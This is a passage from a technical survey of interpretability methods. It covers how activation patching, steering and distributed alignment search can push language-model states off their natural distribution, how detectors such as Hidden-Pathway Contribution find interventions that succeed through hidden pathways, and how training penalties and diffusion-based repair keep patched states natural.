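where Iₖ is the set of values that coordinate k takes somewhere in M. The formula means that M contains every combination of these values. If it does, no swap can leave it. To prove the converse, take three coordinates and any values a, b and c that they take separately. Some member of M has a as its first coordinate, another has b as its second, and another has c as its third. Start from the first of these, copy in b from the second, then copy in c from the third. Neither swap leaves a closed set, so (a, b, c) belongs to M.

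If M is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points, every Iₖ is an interval and M is a box with sides parallel to the axes. So discs, ellipses and tilted rectangles aren't closed. Some non-convex sets are also closed, such as the four corners of an upright square.

So every value of one part that a researcher swaps must be possible alongside every value of the others. This condition is weaker than statistical independence, because some combinations may be much rarer than others. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), a study of how to learn representations with separate factors, makes the same distinction. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) calls the condition "independent support" and proves, under a mild assumption about probabilities, that two variables must meet it if neither causes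 the other, even when they share a hidden cause.

The addition network that receives digits only in ascending order fails the condition. If one input in a thousand were out of order, the network's patched state (3, 9) could occur, and would be natural but rare.

Whether a patch leaves the natural states depends on the directions the researcher patches along. If the natural states form the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), swapping one of the original coordinates between two states can produce (1, 0), which is off the segment. Swapping components along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) always gives a state on the segment, because every state there has a zero component along (1, −1). A rotation like the one in DAS can therefore keep patched states within a segment, but not within a disc, because no rotation turns a disc into a box. If patches always copy several dimensions together as a block,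 the states within each block can have any shape, as long as every natural state of one block can occur with every natural state of the others.

The same geometric problem arises in statistics. Researchers often measure how much a model relies on an input variable by shuffling that variable's values among the cases and seeing how much worse the predictions get. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that when two variables are strongly correlated, the data lie along the diagonal of a square, but shuffling spreads the points over the whole square. Random forests and neural networks then have to predict far from their training data, which exaggerates the importance of correlated variables.

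### Why exact membership is too strict

Steering adds a vector instead of swapping coordinates, and it almost always leaves the natural states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this for the common method of adding the difference between the average states of two groups of prompts. For a given pair of prompts, let g be the squared distance between the steered state on one and the ordinary state on the other. As a function of the network's weights, g equals its Taylor series near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which g is not zero. There are only countably many prompts, so the chance that any of them gives exactly the steered state is still zero.

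The proof also applies when the added vector is tiny. A test of whether a state exactly matches a natural one would therefore reject both a shift of one part in a billion and a shift that turns the output into gibberish. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three language models and found none whose states came close to the steered ones, but no search can cover every prompt. Researchers need a distance measure to say how far an intervention departs from natural states.

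### Measuring three common methods

Grant and colleagues used the *earth mover's distance* (EMD). The EMD between two sets of points is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing the points of one set with the points of the other. For example, if the natural states are 0 and 1 and the modified states are 0.2 and 1.4, the EMD is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3.

Two samples of natural states don't coincide either, so the raw distance needs a baseline. Each modified state has a natural counterpart that the intervention tries to imitate. Grant and colleagues measured the distance from a natural sample H to the modified states Ĥ, and subtracted the distance from H to the natural counterparts H′:

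excess = EMD(H, Ĥ) − EMD(H, H′)

If the counterparts in the example are 0.1 and 0.9, the baseline is 0.1 and the excess is 0.2. They applied this to three methods:

| Method | Model | Modified states | Natural counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average over all layers | States from 100 contexts, at four token positions, with a mean difference added or subtracted | States that have the property the patch should create |
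| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 reconstructed states | The states that the autoencoder had encoded |
| Boundless DAS | Alpaca, on the price task | 1,000 patched states | States with the variable values the patch should create |

The mean-difference experiment was about how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. All three methods moved states away from the natural ones, even those that changed the output as intended. Natural and modified states also looked different when Grant and colleagues plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation.

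These measurements show that divergence is common, but not how many individual states are unnatural, because EMD compares whole sets of states. If half the natural states are 0 and half are 1, and a patch turns every state into 1, the EMD is 0.5 even though every patched state is natural. The three results are also hard to compare because states differ in size between models and layers.

A measurable departure from natural states may also make little difference to the later layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved states step by step towards different targets and recorded where the output changed fastest. The fastest change typically came around step 41 for natural targets and for sparse autoencoder reconstructions of them, but around step 52 for random targets. The reconstructions therefore behaved almost like natural states, with a small systematic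 shift.

The distance an intervention moves a state can be judged against how much states naturally vary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies how Gemma 3 generates its stated confidence, compares the shifts from steering, patching and noise with the usual differences between states in 3,000 trials. The interventions shifted the states about equally at two neighbouring positions, but only those at one position strongly affected the stated confidence, so general disruption is a poor explanation of the effect. The comparison doesn't rule out that the intervention at the effective position worked through a route that is inactive in ordinary runs.

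### Changes that later layers ignore

The simplest harmless divergence is one that has no effect on the computation after the site. Grant and colleagues generalize the null space of a matrix to any later computation ψ and any set of states X. The *behavioural null space* is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

If ψ multiplies the state by a matrix, the behavioural null space includes the matrix's ordinary null space. For other functions ψ, it can depend on which states are in X. For example, many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. If X consists of −5 and −3, adding 2 gives −3 and −1, so both outputs stay at zero and 2 belongs to the behavioural null space. Adding 4 gives −1 and 1, which changes the second output from 0 to 1, so 4 doesn't belong.

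Some harmless changes come instead from correlations between parts of the state. Suppose the state has two parts, a and b, and the next layer computes

a + 10 · sign(b)

where sign(b) is 1 for positive b and −1 for negative b. The natural states are (2, 1), (8, 4), (2, −1) and (8, −4), so b is always half as large as a but can have either sign. Copying b from (2, 1) into (8, 4) gives (8, 1), which never occurs naturally. The result is still 18, because only the sign of b matters. Grant and colleagues call a part like b *behaviourally binary*.

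A patch that changes the sign of b also works. Copying b from (2, −1) into (8, 4) gives (8, −1), and the result is −2, the same as for the natural state (8, −4). The four natural states are not closed under swaps, but they are if we record only the sign of b, because both values of a occur with both signs. In cases like this one, only the values that the later layers distinguish have to vary independently, not the exact numbers.

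### Harm depends on the claim

In their conference talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does X from finding *the* pathway that does X. Suppose a patch produces the right output through a unit that is inactive on every real input. Researchers have then found a pathway that does X, because the weights contain it, but they haven't found "the pathway" if that means the one the network normally uses. The dispute over dormant directions in GPT-2 was partly about which of these claims a successful patch supports.

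The harm also depends on how detailed the claim is. Suppose the next layer multiplies the state by the row (1, −1). The state (3, 1) gives 3 − 1 = 2. Adding (1, 1), which is in the null space, changes the state to (4, 2), which gives 4 − 2 = 2. This change invalidates a claim about the size of the two terms but not a claim about the result.

For this reason, Grant and colleagues argue that nobody can make a definitive list of harmless divergences. Relaxing a claim can make a previously harmful divergence harmless. A researcher may even leave the natural states on purpose, for example to test whether a direction is in the null space.

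Divergence is *pernicious* if it undermines the claim at hand. To build detectors for pernicious divergence, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, consider only claims about the natural mechanism. They call an intervention pernicious for such claims if its result depends on later computation that doesn't occur in natural runs with the same output. This definition rules out (3, 2, 1) in the three-unit network, where the effect runs through a unit that is always zero on real inputs. It allows (8, −1) in the sign example if the later layers respond only to the sign.

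### One added vector, two different routes

A *hidden pathway* is any unit, direction or larger part of the network that is inactive on the natural states for a given context but becomes active under an intervention and influences the output. An intervention can activate such a pathway through a dormant direction. Grant and colleagues use a small network to show that ordinary mean-difference patching can also activate one, without any search for a direction.

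The state h has four numbers and feeds three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural states, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. Subtracting the class-B average from the class-A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class-B state should change its class to A.

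| State | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

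Both patches succeed, but the first works only through u₃, which is zero on all four natural states. The second works through u₁, which is also active in the first class-A state. The scores don't show this difference, since 0.5 and 0.25 are exactly the scores of the two natural class-A states.

On the first class-A state, u₁ receives 0.75 before the subtraction of 0.5, all of it from h₁. After the second patch, u₁ still receives 0.75, but 0.375 comes from h₁, 0.125 from h₂ and 0.25 from h₄, which is zero on both natural class-A states. The patch is therefore evidence that u₁ can cause a class-A output, but not that the network normally activates u₁ through this combination of inputs.

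### Projecting back onto class A

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point in the *convex hull* of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural states. Here the hull is the line segment between the two class-A states. After this projection, the first patch no longer activates u₃ or changes the decision. They conclude that divergence produced the original effect, not the natural mechanism.

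The conclusion about the first patch is right, but the projection doesn't show it. The midpoint of the segment, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the nearest point to both patched states, so the projection cancels both flips, including the one through u₁.

The midpoint, which is the average class-A state, is itself a poor reference because no input produces it and its score is 0, so the network assigns it to class B. Projecting onto a flat surface fitted to the class-A states, which Grant and colleagues treat as equivalent, leads to the same midpoint. Distance doesn't distinguish the two patched states either, because both are 0.5 from the hull and about 0.87 from the nearest natural state.

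Their other suggestion, to check which ReLU units are active, does distinguish the two patches. It flags the first because u₃ is never active on natural states, and accepts the second because u₁ is active on some of them. In a large network, this check needs a good sample of natural states.

A check for silent units can also miss pernicious divergence. In another example, the output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

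and only its sign matters. On natural states h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and h₃ and h₄ decide the output. Take the base state (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, the same as the source. Every number in this state has a value that occurs naturally, and no silent unit becomes active. Yet the patch works only by breaking the cancellation. Copying h₁ and h₂ together gives (3, 3, 1, 1) and has no effect on the output.

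Grant and colleagues call such pairs *balanced subspaces* and think exact ones are unlikely in practice. But Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in trained networks often partly cancel each other's output, and copying one side of a partial cancellation could have a similar but weaker effect.

### Changes that stay dormant until the context changes

A patched state can pass every test in one setting and fail in another. Grant and colleagues call a change *dormant* if it has no effect on behaviour in the contexts C₁ that a researcher tested but does have an effect somewhere in the full set of contexts C. With the behavioural null space restricted to a set of contexts, the dormant changes are

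N(ψ, X, C₁) \ N(ψ, X, C)

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second".

They extend the ReLU network with a third class, C, and a number c that comes from the context, such as another part of the input. The scores are now

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
B: 0.25
C: u₃ + c − 1

The network answers with the highest-scoring class, and ties go to the class listed first. The first patched state has u₃ = 0.5 and the other units at zero, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. With c = 0, the network answers A, as the researcher intended. Once c exceeds 0.75, it answers C.

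No natural state behaves like this for c between 0.75 and 1. At c = 0.9, class C scores 0.4 on the patched state but −0.1 on every natural state. Grant and colleagues give 1 as the upper end of this range because class C's score on natural states is negative when c is below 1. With their weights, the range actually extends to 1.25, because class C's score must also exceed class B's score of 0.25. The second patched state has the same unit values as the first natural class-A state, so it gives the same answers in every context, and only the flip through the hidden pathway leaves a dormant change.

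Trained transformers show something similar to this constructed case when researchers simplify their states. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) uses methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering to simplify the states of models trained on tasks that include balancing brackets and completing code. The simplified models matched the originals well on inputs like those in training, but less well on tests that required systematic generalization. They sometimes failed where the original model generalized, and sometimes did better than the original.

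Finding every dormant change would require testing every context, which is impossible for a language model. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and test whether an intervention's effect depends on context. They also adapt a training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to keep patched states closer to natural ones. But they stress that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

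*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies networks made by merging others, follows both recommendations. Its main intervention moved states by 1.5–3.6% of their length at layer depth 3 and by 5.3–14.3% at depth 25. The shift was 0.06–0.13 of the natural spread of states between prompts early in the network and at most 0.60 of it later. The paper treats stronger versions of the intervention as off-manifold and interprets only the order of their effects, not their size. It also looks for effects that appear in one configuration and vanish or reverse in another, as a hidden pathway would be expected to produce. This search can find a hidden pathway only if it includes a context where the pathway changes the result. In the toy network, a researcher who tried c = 0, 0.5 and 2 would find nothing suspicious, because at c = 2 the natural states also give C.

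## Detecting interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism

A researcher who suspects that a patch works through a hidden pathway could measure how far the patched state lies from natural ones, or look for later units that are never active on real inputs. To find out how often such a test is right, they need interventions whose pathway to the output they already know, which they don't have in an ordinary trained network.

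### Planting a known answer

The usual solution is to build a known mechanism into a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes doing this by compiling a program into a network's weights, or by training a network so that interventions on it give the results that a chosen algorithm predicts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a model with a built-in circuit for indirect object identification, so researchers can check directly whether a search finds the right connections.

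Researchers can use known circuits to detect when a score favors the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared known circuits with altered circuits of the same size. On one small model, a faithfulness score based on zero ablation ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the worse circuit matched the model's answers on new prompts 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better one.

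Testing for hidden pathways requires a pathway that ordinary runs never use. Liu and Chen added such pathways to four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and the versions of Pythia with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each planted pathway has 24 units, sits two or four layers after the site of the intervention, and stays inactive on every benchmark prompt, so it doesn't change any of the model's ordinary decisions. When an intervention pushes the state past its natural range in a planted direction, the logit difference typically changes by 3 for each natural standard deviation beyond that range.

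Because Liu and Chen can switch the pathway off, they can measure how much each intervention depends on it. If the logit difference favours the new answer by 4 with the pathway on and by 1 with it off, the pathway accounts for three quarters of the difference. They call an intervention *pathway-dominated* if this share exceeds one half. The labels cover only the planted pathway, so an intervention whose success counts as genuine could still use an unknown hidden pathway of the model's own.

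They planted four families of pathway:

- *Silent* pathways use neurons that are inactive on natural runs.
- *Hijack* pathways use neurons that are active on natural runs, but drive them outside their usual range.
- *Distributed* pathways spread the out-of-range activity over many neurons.
- *In-range* pathways keep every neuron within its usual range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

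In one of the two main tasks, an intervention on the subject of a sentence should change the gender of the model's answer. In the other, subject–verb agreement, it should switch the verb between singular and plural. The interventions include whole-state patching, adding mean differences, DAS, and DAS mixed with random directions. Restricted DAS must also avoid the 32 directions in which states at the site vary most and the direction DAS finds in the unmodified model. This restriction removes much of the natural signal. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, site, pathway and random seed, including runs without a planted pathway.

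### Detectors that look at the site

The simplest detectors measure how unusual the modified state is. *Nearest-neighbour distance* is its distance to the closest states in a sample of natural states. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far it is from the average natural state, relative to how much natural states vary in each direction. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of length 1 counts as 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second. *Local-PCA distance* fits a flat surface to a small neighbourhood of natural states and measures the modified state's distance from it.

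An algorithm in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* adds a test of behaviour:

1. Find the natural states of the intended class that are closest to the modified state, and fit a flat surface to them.
2. Project the modified state onto the surface. The difference between the state and its projection is the divergence vector v.
3. Add v to each of a set of natural states and record how much the output changes.
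4. Call v harmless if the largest change is below some tolerance, and harmful otherwise.

This algorithm can reject a patch that doesn't use a hidden pathway, as it does in the small ReLU network from the previous section. Two patches there change the class from B to A, but only one uses a hidden pathway, through a unit that is inactive on every natural state. The divergence vector v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for that patch and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for the other. Adding v to the four natural states changes the score by at most 0.5 for the first patch and 0.25 for the second, so the algorithm rejects both at any tolerance below 0.25. It tests whether v can affect other states, not whether this particular decision depended on a hidden pathway.

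### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own detector, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), tests the decision itself:

1. Record the usual range of each later MLP neuron on natural runs that give the same output as the intervention.
2. Run the intervention and measure the margin by which the new answer wins.
3. Run it again, but force every neuron that leaves its range back inside.
4. Divide the loss in margin by the median margin on natural runs.

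In the ReLU network, the patch with the hidden pathway gives a score of 0.5. All of this score comes from a unit that is zero on natural class-A states, so clamping that unit removes it entirely. The natural class-A scores are 0.25 and 0.5, with a median of 0.375, so the patch's HPC is 0.5/0.375, or about 1.3. The other patch keeps every unit within its range and has an HPC of 0.

This is the *range-clamping* version. A simpler version only silences neurons that are never active on natural runs, so it misses most hijack and distributed pathways. Two other versions project the later activity onto a surface fitted to natural runs, in one case only to nearby runs. These two can in principle detect an unnatural combination of values even if each value is normal.

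### The results

Liu and Chen score the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family, which is worse than chance, because the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to the natural states than the genuine successes were. On subject–verb agreement, both distances scored 0.20–0.47 in GPT-2 and Qwen and were near chance in the Pythia models. Range clamping scored 0.82–1.00 on silent, hijack and distributed pathways in all four models.

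Liu and Chen suggest that a small move can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. Suppose the original answer leads by 3 logits. An overshoot of just over one standard deviation along a planted direction is enough to reverse that lead, and this is a very short distance if natural states hardly vary in that direction. Changing the answer through the natural mechanism may require moving the state most of the way from one class to the other.

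Site distance scores higher when the comparison includes failed interventions, but researchers usually want to check a patch that has worked. With failures included, local-PCA distance scored 0.65–0.84 at finding interventions dominated by a silent, hijack or distributed pathway, because larger moves activate these pathways more often.

Measuring distance in the later layers helps, but less than clamping does. Among successful interventions, the distance of later MLP activity from natural activity scored 0.57–0.94 on the same three families. Unusual activity does not always contribute to the answer, and clamping tests whether it does.

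In-range pathways are much harder to detect:

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance at the site | HPC, range clamping | HPC, local projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

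In GPT-2, range clamping scored 0.94 on the agreement task but only 0.54 on the gender task, where local projection scored 0.57. No detector worked reliably on the gender task in Qwen, although only 6 of its 24 configurations had enough interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism to score.

These figures are averages over configurations, and results for single configurations are unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the score for range clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

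They also report lower scores after pooling all interventions. On the GPT-2 gender task, range clamping scores 0.68–0.77 for the three easier families. These lower scores are less worrying than they look because, before pooling, they replaced each score with its rank within its configuration. This lowers any detector's pooled score when configurations differ in their share of wrong-mechanism successes. With two equally large configurations with shares of 90% and 10%, a perfect detector would score only 0.68 after pooling.

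### Site checks in current use

Researchers already use site distance as evidence that their interventions are sound. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that its modified states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within about 10% of theirs. The changes were therefore small, but on Liu and Chen's gender task, the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be the ones that stayed closer to natural states.

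The *reward-lens* library automates such a check for reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. It fits a mean and covariance to each component's natural states, and flags a patch if the patched state's Mahalanobis distance from them exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score between the two answers, and harmless otherwise. Its documentation reports no test of these labels and describes the check as a partial mitigation.

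The threshold seems far too low. For a d-dimensional distribution with a known, full-rank covariance, the root-mean-square Mahalanobis distance is exactly √d. The Skywork reward model used to validate the library has 4,096-dimensional states, so a typical natural state would have a distance of about 64. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) avoids this problem by reducing the number of dimensions and then setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of natural distances.

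A better threshold would not fix the labels, because a genuine success also has a large effect. Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.28–0.50 among successful interventions in Qwen, though it did better in GPT-2. The library's main patches also copy a component's entire output from a real run, so the copied vector is natural for that component. Only its combination with the rest of the run could be unnatural, and a check on the component alone cannot detect that. A flag from this library is a reason to look more closely at a patch, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the patch used the normal mechanism.

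### How often DAS takes the planted route

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated, compared with only 6–25% for in-range pathways. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the shares for the three easier families were 0.2–7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. DAS apparently uses whichever route changes the answer most easily. The exact percentages therefore depend on the strength of the pathways, which Liu and Chen set by hand.

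An intervention can also succeed through a pathway that was absent when DAS learned the direction. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified GPT-2, then applied the direction, with some overshoot, to a model with one of the three easier pathways. Of the successful gender interventions, 56–77% were pathway-dominated.

They tried to prevent this in GPT-2 by adding a penalty to the training objective for later MLP activity far from the natural activity for the intended answer. On the gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes dominated by these pathways from 98.5–100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed for restricted DAS, because it can steer the search towards the natural mechanism only if the search is free to use that mechanism. Restricted DAS succeeded less often with the penalty, and 92–100% of its remaining gender successes still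 depended on the planted pathway.

### Models with nothing planted

Liu and Chen estimated how common the problem is in unmodified models by counting successful interventions with a range-clamping HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplies more than a typical natural margin. For whole-state patching, mean differences and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and almost zero in Qwen. The average correlation between site distance and HPC was weak, ranging from −0.15 to 0.21.

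Restricted DAS in Qwen was the exception. When Liu and Chen excluded the ordinary DAS direction and only the one or four directions of greatest variation, about 30% of the successes on agreement had an HPC above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12–14% of those on gender. All these cases occurred at the final token and involved neurons that are active on natural runs but went outside their natural range. With 32 directions excluded, only 2 of 55 agreement successes had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen treat these cases as candidates for success through the wrong mechanism, because they cannot confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway, and clamping can itself trigger compensation in later layers.

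Success in a restricted subspace is not always suspicious. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS with the single direction of greatest variation excluded succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The natural signal probably extends beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues argued in their reply about interpretability illusions.

Planting pathways in a model tests what a detector can find, but doesn't measure how often such pathways arise in training. In models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks seldom depend on MLP neurons outside their range, but almost no evidence about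 whether they depend on unnatural combinations of in-range activations.

The rates are also compatible with Makelov and colleagues' expectation that dormant pathways are common in MLP blocks. In their GPT-2 example, the patch sent later attention heads a signal they also receive on other natural prompts, so the later neurons might stay within their usual range.

HPC clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can detect a route through later attention patterns, like those Tanyel and Ayvaz found, only if the route also pushes these MLP neurons out of range.

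## Methods that keep modified states natural

Hidden-Pathway Contribution checks an intervention after it runs. Other methods try to keep the modified state natural, or correct it before later layers process it.

Researchers use these methods both to control networks and to explain them. Control requires only that the output text have the intended property and still read well. When the goal is explanation, a correction must also remove the error without removing the variable under study or adding information that the patch didn't contain. Otherwise, the experiment no longer tests the original hypothesis, however natural the state looks.

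### Training towards natural examples

Ordinary DAS chooses directions only by their effect on the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* adds the *counterfactual latent loss*, which depends on the patched state itself. Suppose a patch should set one variable of the high-level model to u and leave another at w. Researchers collect natural states from inputs for which the high-level model gives exactly these values, and average them to get a target, h_CL. The loss for a patched state ĥ is

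½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight ε, to the usual DAS loss.

In the three-unit network, with state (x, 0, x) and output 2·h₂ + h₃, the target for a patch from x = 5 into x = 1 is (5, 0, 5):

| Part of the state copied | Patched state | Output | Counterfactual latent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 11.6 |
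| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 7.6 |
| Projection on (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | −0.5 |

The output is right in every row, so only the new term distinguishes the patches. It is highest for the disputed direction, which works through the dormant unit h₂. Distance from the line of natural states would reverse the order of the first two rows. The counterfactual latent loss instead measures distance to the *intended* state. This may help against hidden pathways, because the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism in Liu and Chen's gender task tended to lie close to natural states. However, Grant and colleagues did not test the loss on a network with a known hidden pathway.

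The method was tested on Alpaca with Boundless DAS and the price task. Because prices vary continuously, the dataset seldom contained a natural state with the right combination of values, so an extra prompt had to be generated for each patch. At small values of ε, patched states moved closer to natural ones, as measured by earth mover's distance (EMD), while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed about the same.

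A second version of the loss compares only the parts of ĥ and h_CL that lie in the subspaces assigned to the high-level variables. Grant and colleagues tried it on artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. The meaningful dimensions formed a grid of ten classes, and a small network learned to name the class. They then trained one alignment with the usual DAS loss alone and another with the new loss alone:

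| Training loss | EMD in the two meaningful dimensions | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS loss | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The second row is better evidence for the alignment than its tiny lead in IIA suggests. The new loss never uses the network's output, so training didn't target the answer, yet the patches still changed it correctly.

The new loss also did better when Grant and colleagues trained an alignment on a tightly spaced group of classes and tested it on a widely spaced one, or the reverse. Across 30 runs, EMD in training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the other group. Part of that correlation may arise because the choice of loss affects both quantities.

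The method's weak point is its target. An average of natural states may not be natural, as the average class-A state in Grant and colleagues' ReLU network shows. Sometimes there is no target, because no input gives the intended combination of values and so there are no states to average. The second version can also fail when used alone. If the patch acts along a direction in which natural states never vary, the base, source and target all agree along it. The loss is then at its minimum even though the patch does nothing, which a low IIA would reveal.

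### Matching the source's output distribution

DAS trains on a single correct answer, although a model may divide its probability among several. For "New York is in the country of", the model might give "America" a higher probability than "the U.S.". Concept DAS (CDAS), which Bao (2026) discusses in *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, trains on a whole distribution instead. It patches a subspace as DAS does, then adjusts the subspace so that the patched run's predictions match those of the ordinary run on the source input. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence.

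This makes the outputs natural, but not necessarily the states. In the three-unit network, copying the projection onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 would satisfy the CDAS objective perfectly even though it works through the dormant unit. The objective should prevent overshoot, as matching the source run's distribution prevented it at the readout in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments.

Bao and colleagues first presented CDAS as a way to locate causal variables, but discussions with reviewers in 2025 persuaded them that it was a steering method. Multiple-choice questions show the problem with using it to locate variables. A model may work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. Suppose the base question has choices A to D, with C correct, and the source question has choices E to H, with F correct. Copying only the position should change the base answer to B, the second choice. But B isn't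 among the source question's choices, so the source run gives it almost no probability, and matching that run's distribution cannot train the patch to produce B.

Bao tested this on Gemma-2-2B with tasks from the MIB benchmark. The scores are IIA in percent, averaged over layers:

| Task and variable | CDAS | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice, answer letter | 89 | 95 | 61 |
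| Simple multiple choice, answer position | 63 | 77 | 44 |
| Science questions, answer letter | 93 | 88 | 63 |
| Science questions, answer position | 42 | 76 | 43 |
| Two-digit addition, carried digit | 27 | 31 | 29 |

CDAS performs about as well as DAS on the answer letter, which the source run outputs directly, but worse on the answer's position, which is an intermediate variable. No method does well on the carried digit. Bao concludes that CDAS suits variables tied to the output but cannot replace DAS for testing an algorithm's intermediate steps.

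### Projecting back with a generative model

A different kind of method leaves the intervention alone and repairs the state afterwards. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on one billion residual-stream states from web text. During training, they mixed each natural state z₀ with random noise η in proportion t:

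z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tη

The diffusion model learned to predict η − z₀ from z_t and t. To generate a new state, it starts from pure noise and moves in small steps against the predicted direction. To repair an edited state, it starts from a mixture of that state and noise:

1. Edit the state, for instance by adding a steering vector.
2. Rescale each entry so that natural states have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
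3. Mix the result with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5).
4. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
5. Undo the rescaling, insert the state and run the remaining layers.

The noise blurs the details that make the edited state unnatural, and the diffusion model fills in natural ones. It cannot know which details were errors, however. Suppose natural states have two entries, the first normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the second always 0. An edit produces (2, 1). Mixing gives (1 + ½η₁, ½ + ½η₂), and a perfect diffusion model would then turn this into

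(1.41 + 0.71η₁, 0)

The error in the second entry is gone. But the first entry, which was fine, has moved from 2 to 1.41 on average and now contains random noise. The natural state (2, 0) would change in the same way.

The correction preserves more of a value when natural states vary more widely. For a normally distributed entry with standard deviation s, the average result is s/√(s² + 1) times the original value, which is 95% for s = 3 and 29% for s = 0.3. Real states are not normally distributed, and the correction may preserve distinct clusters better than this. Still, it may smooth away a variable that moves the state only slightly, which could be the variable a researcher is studying.

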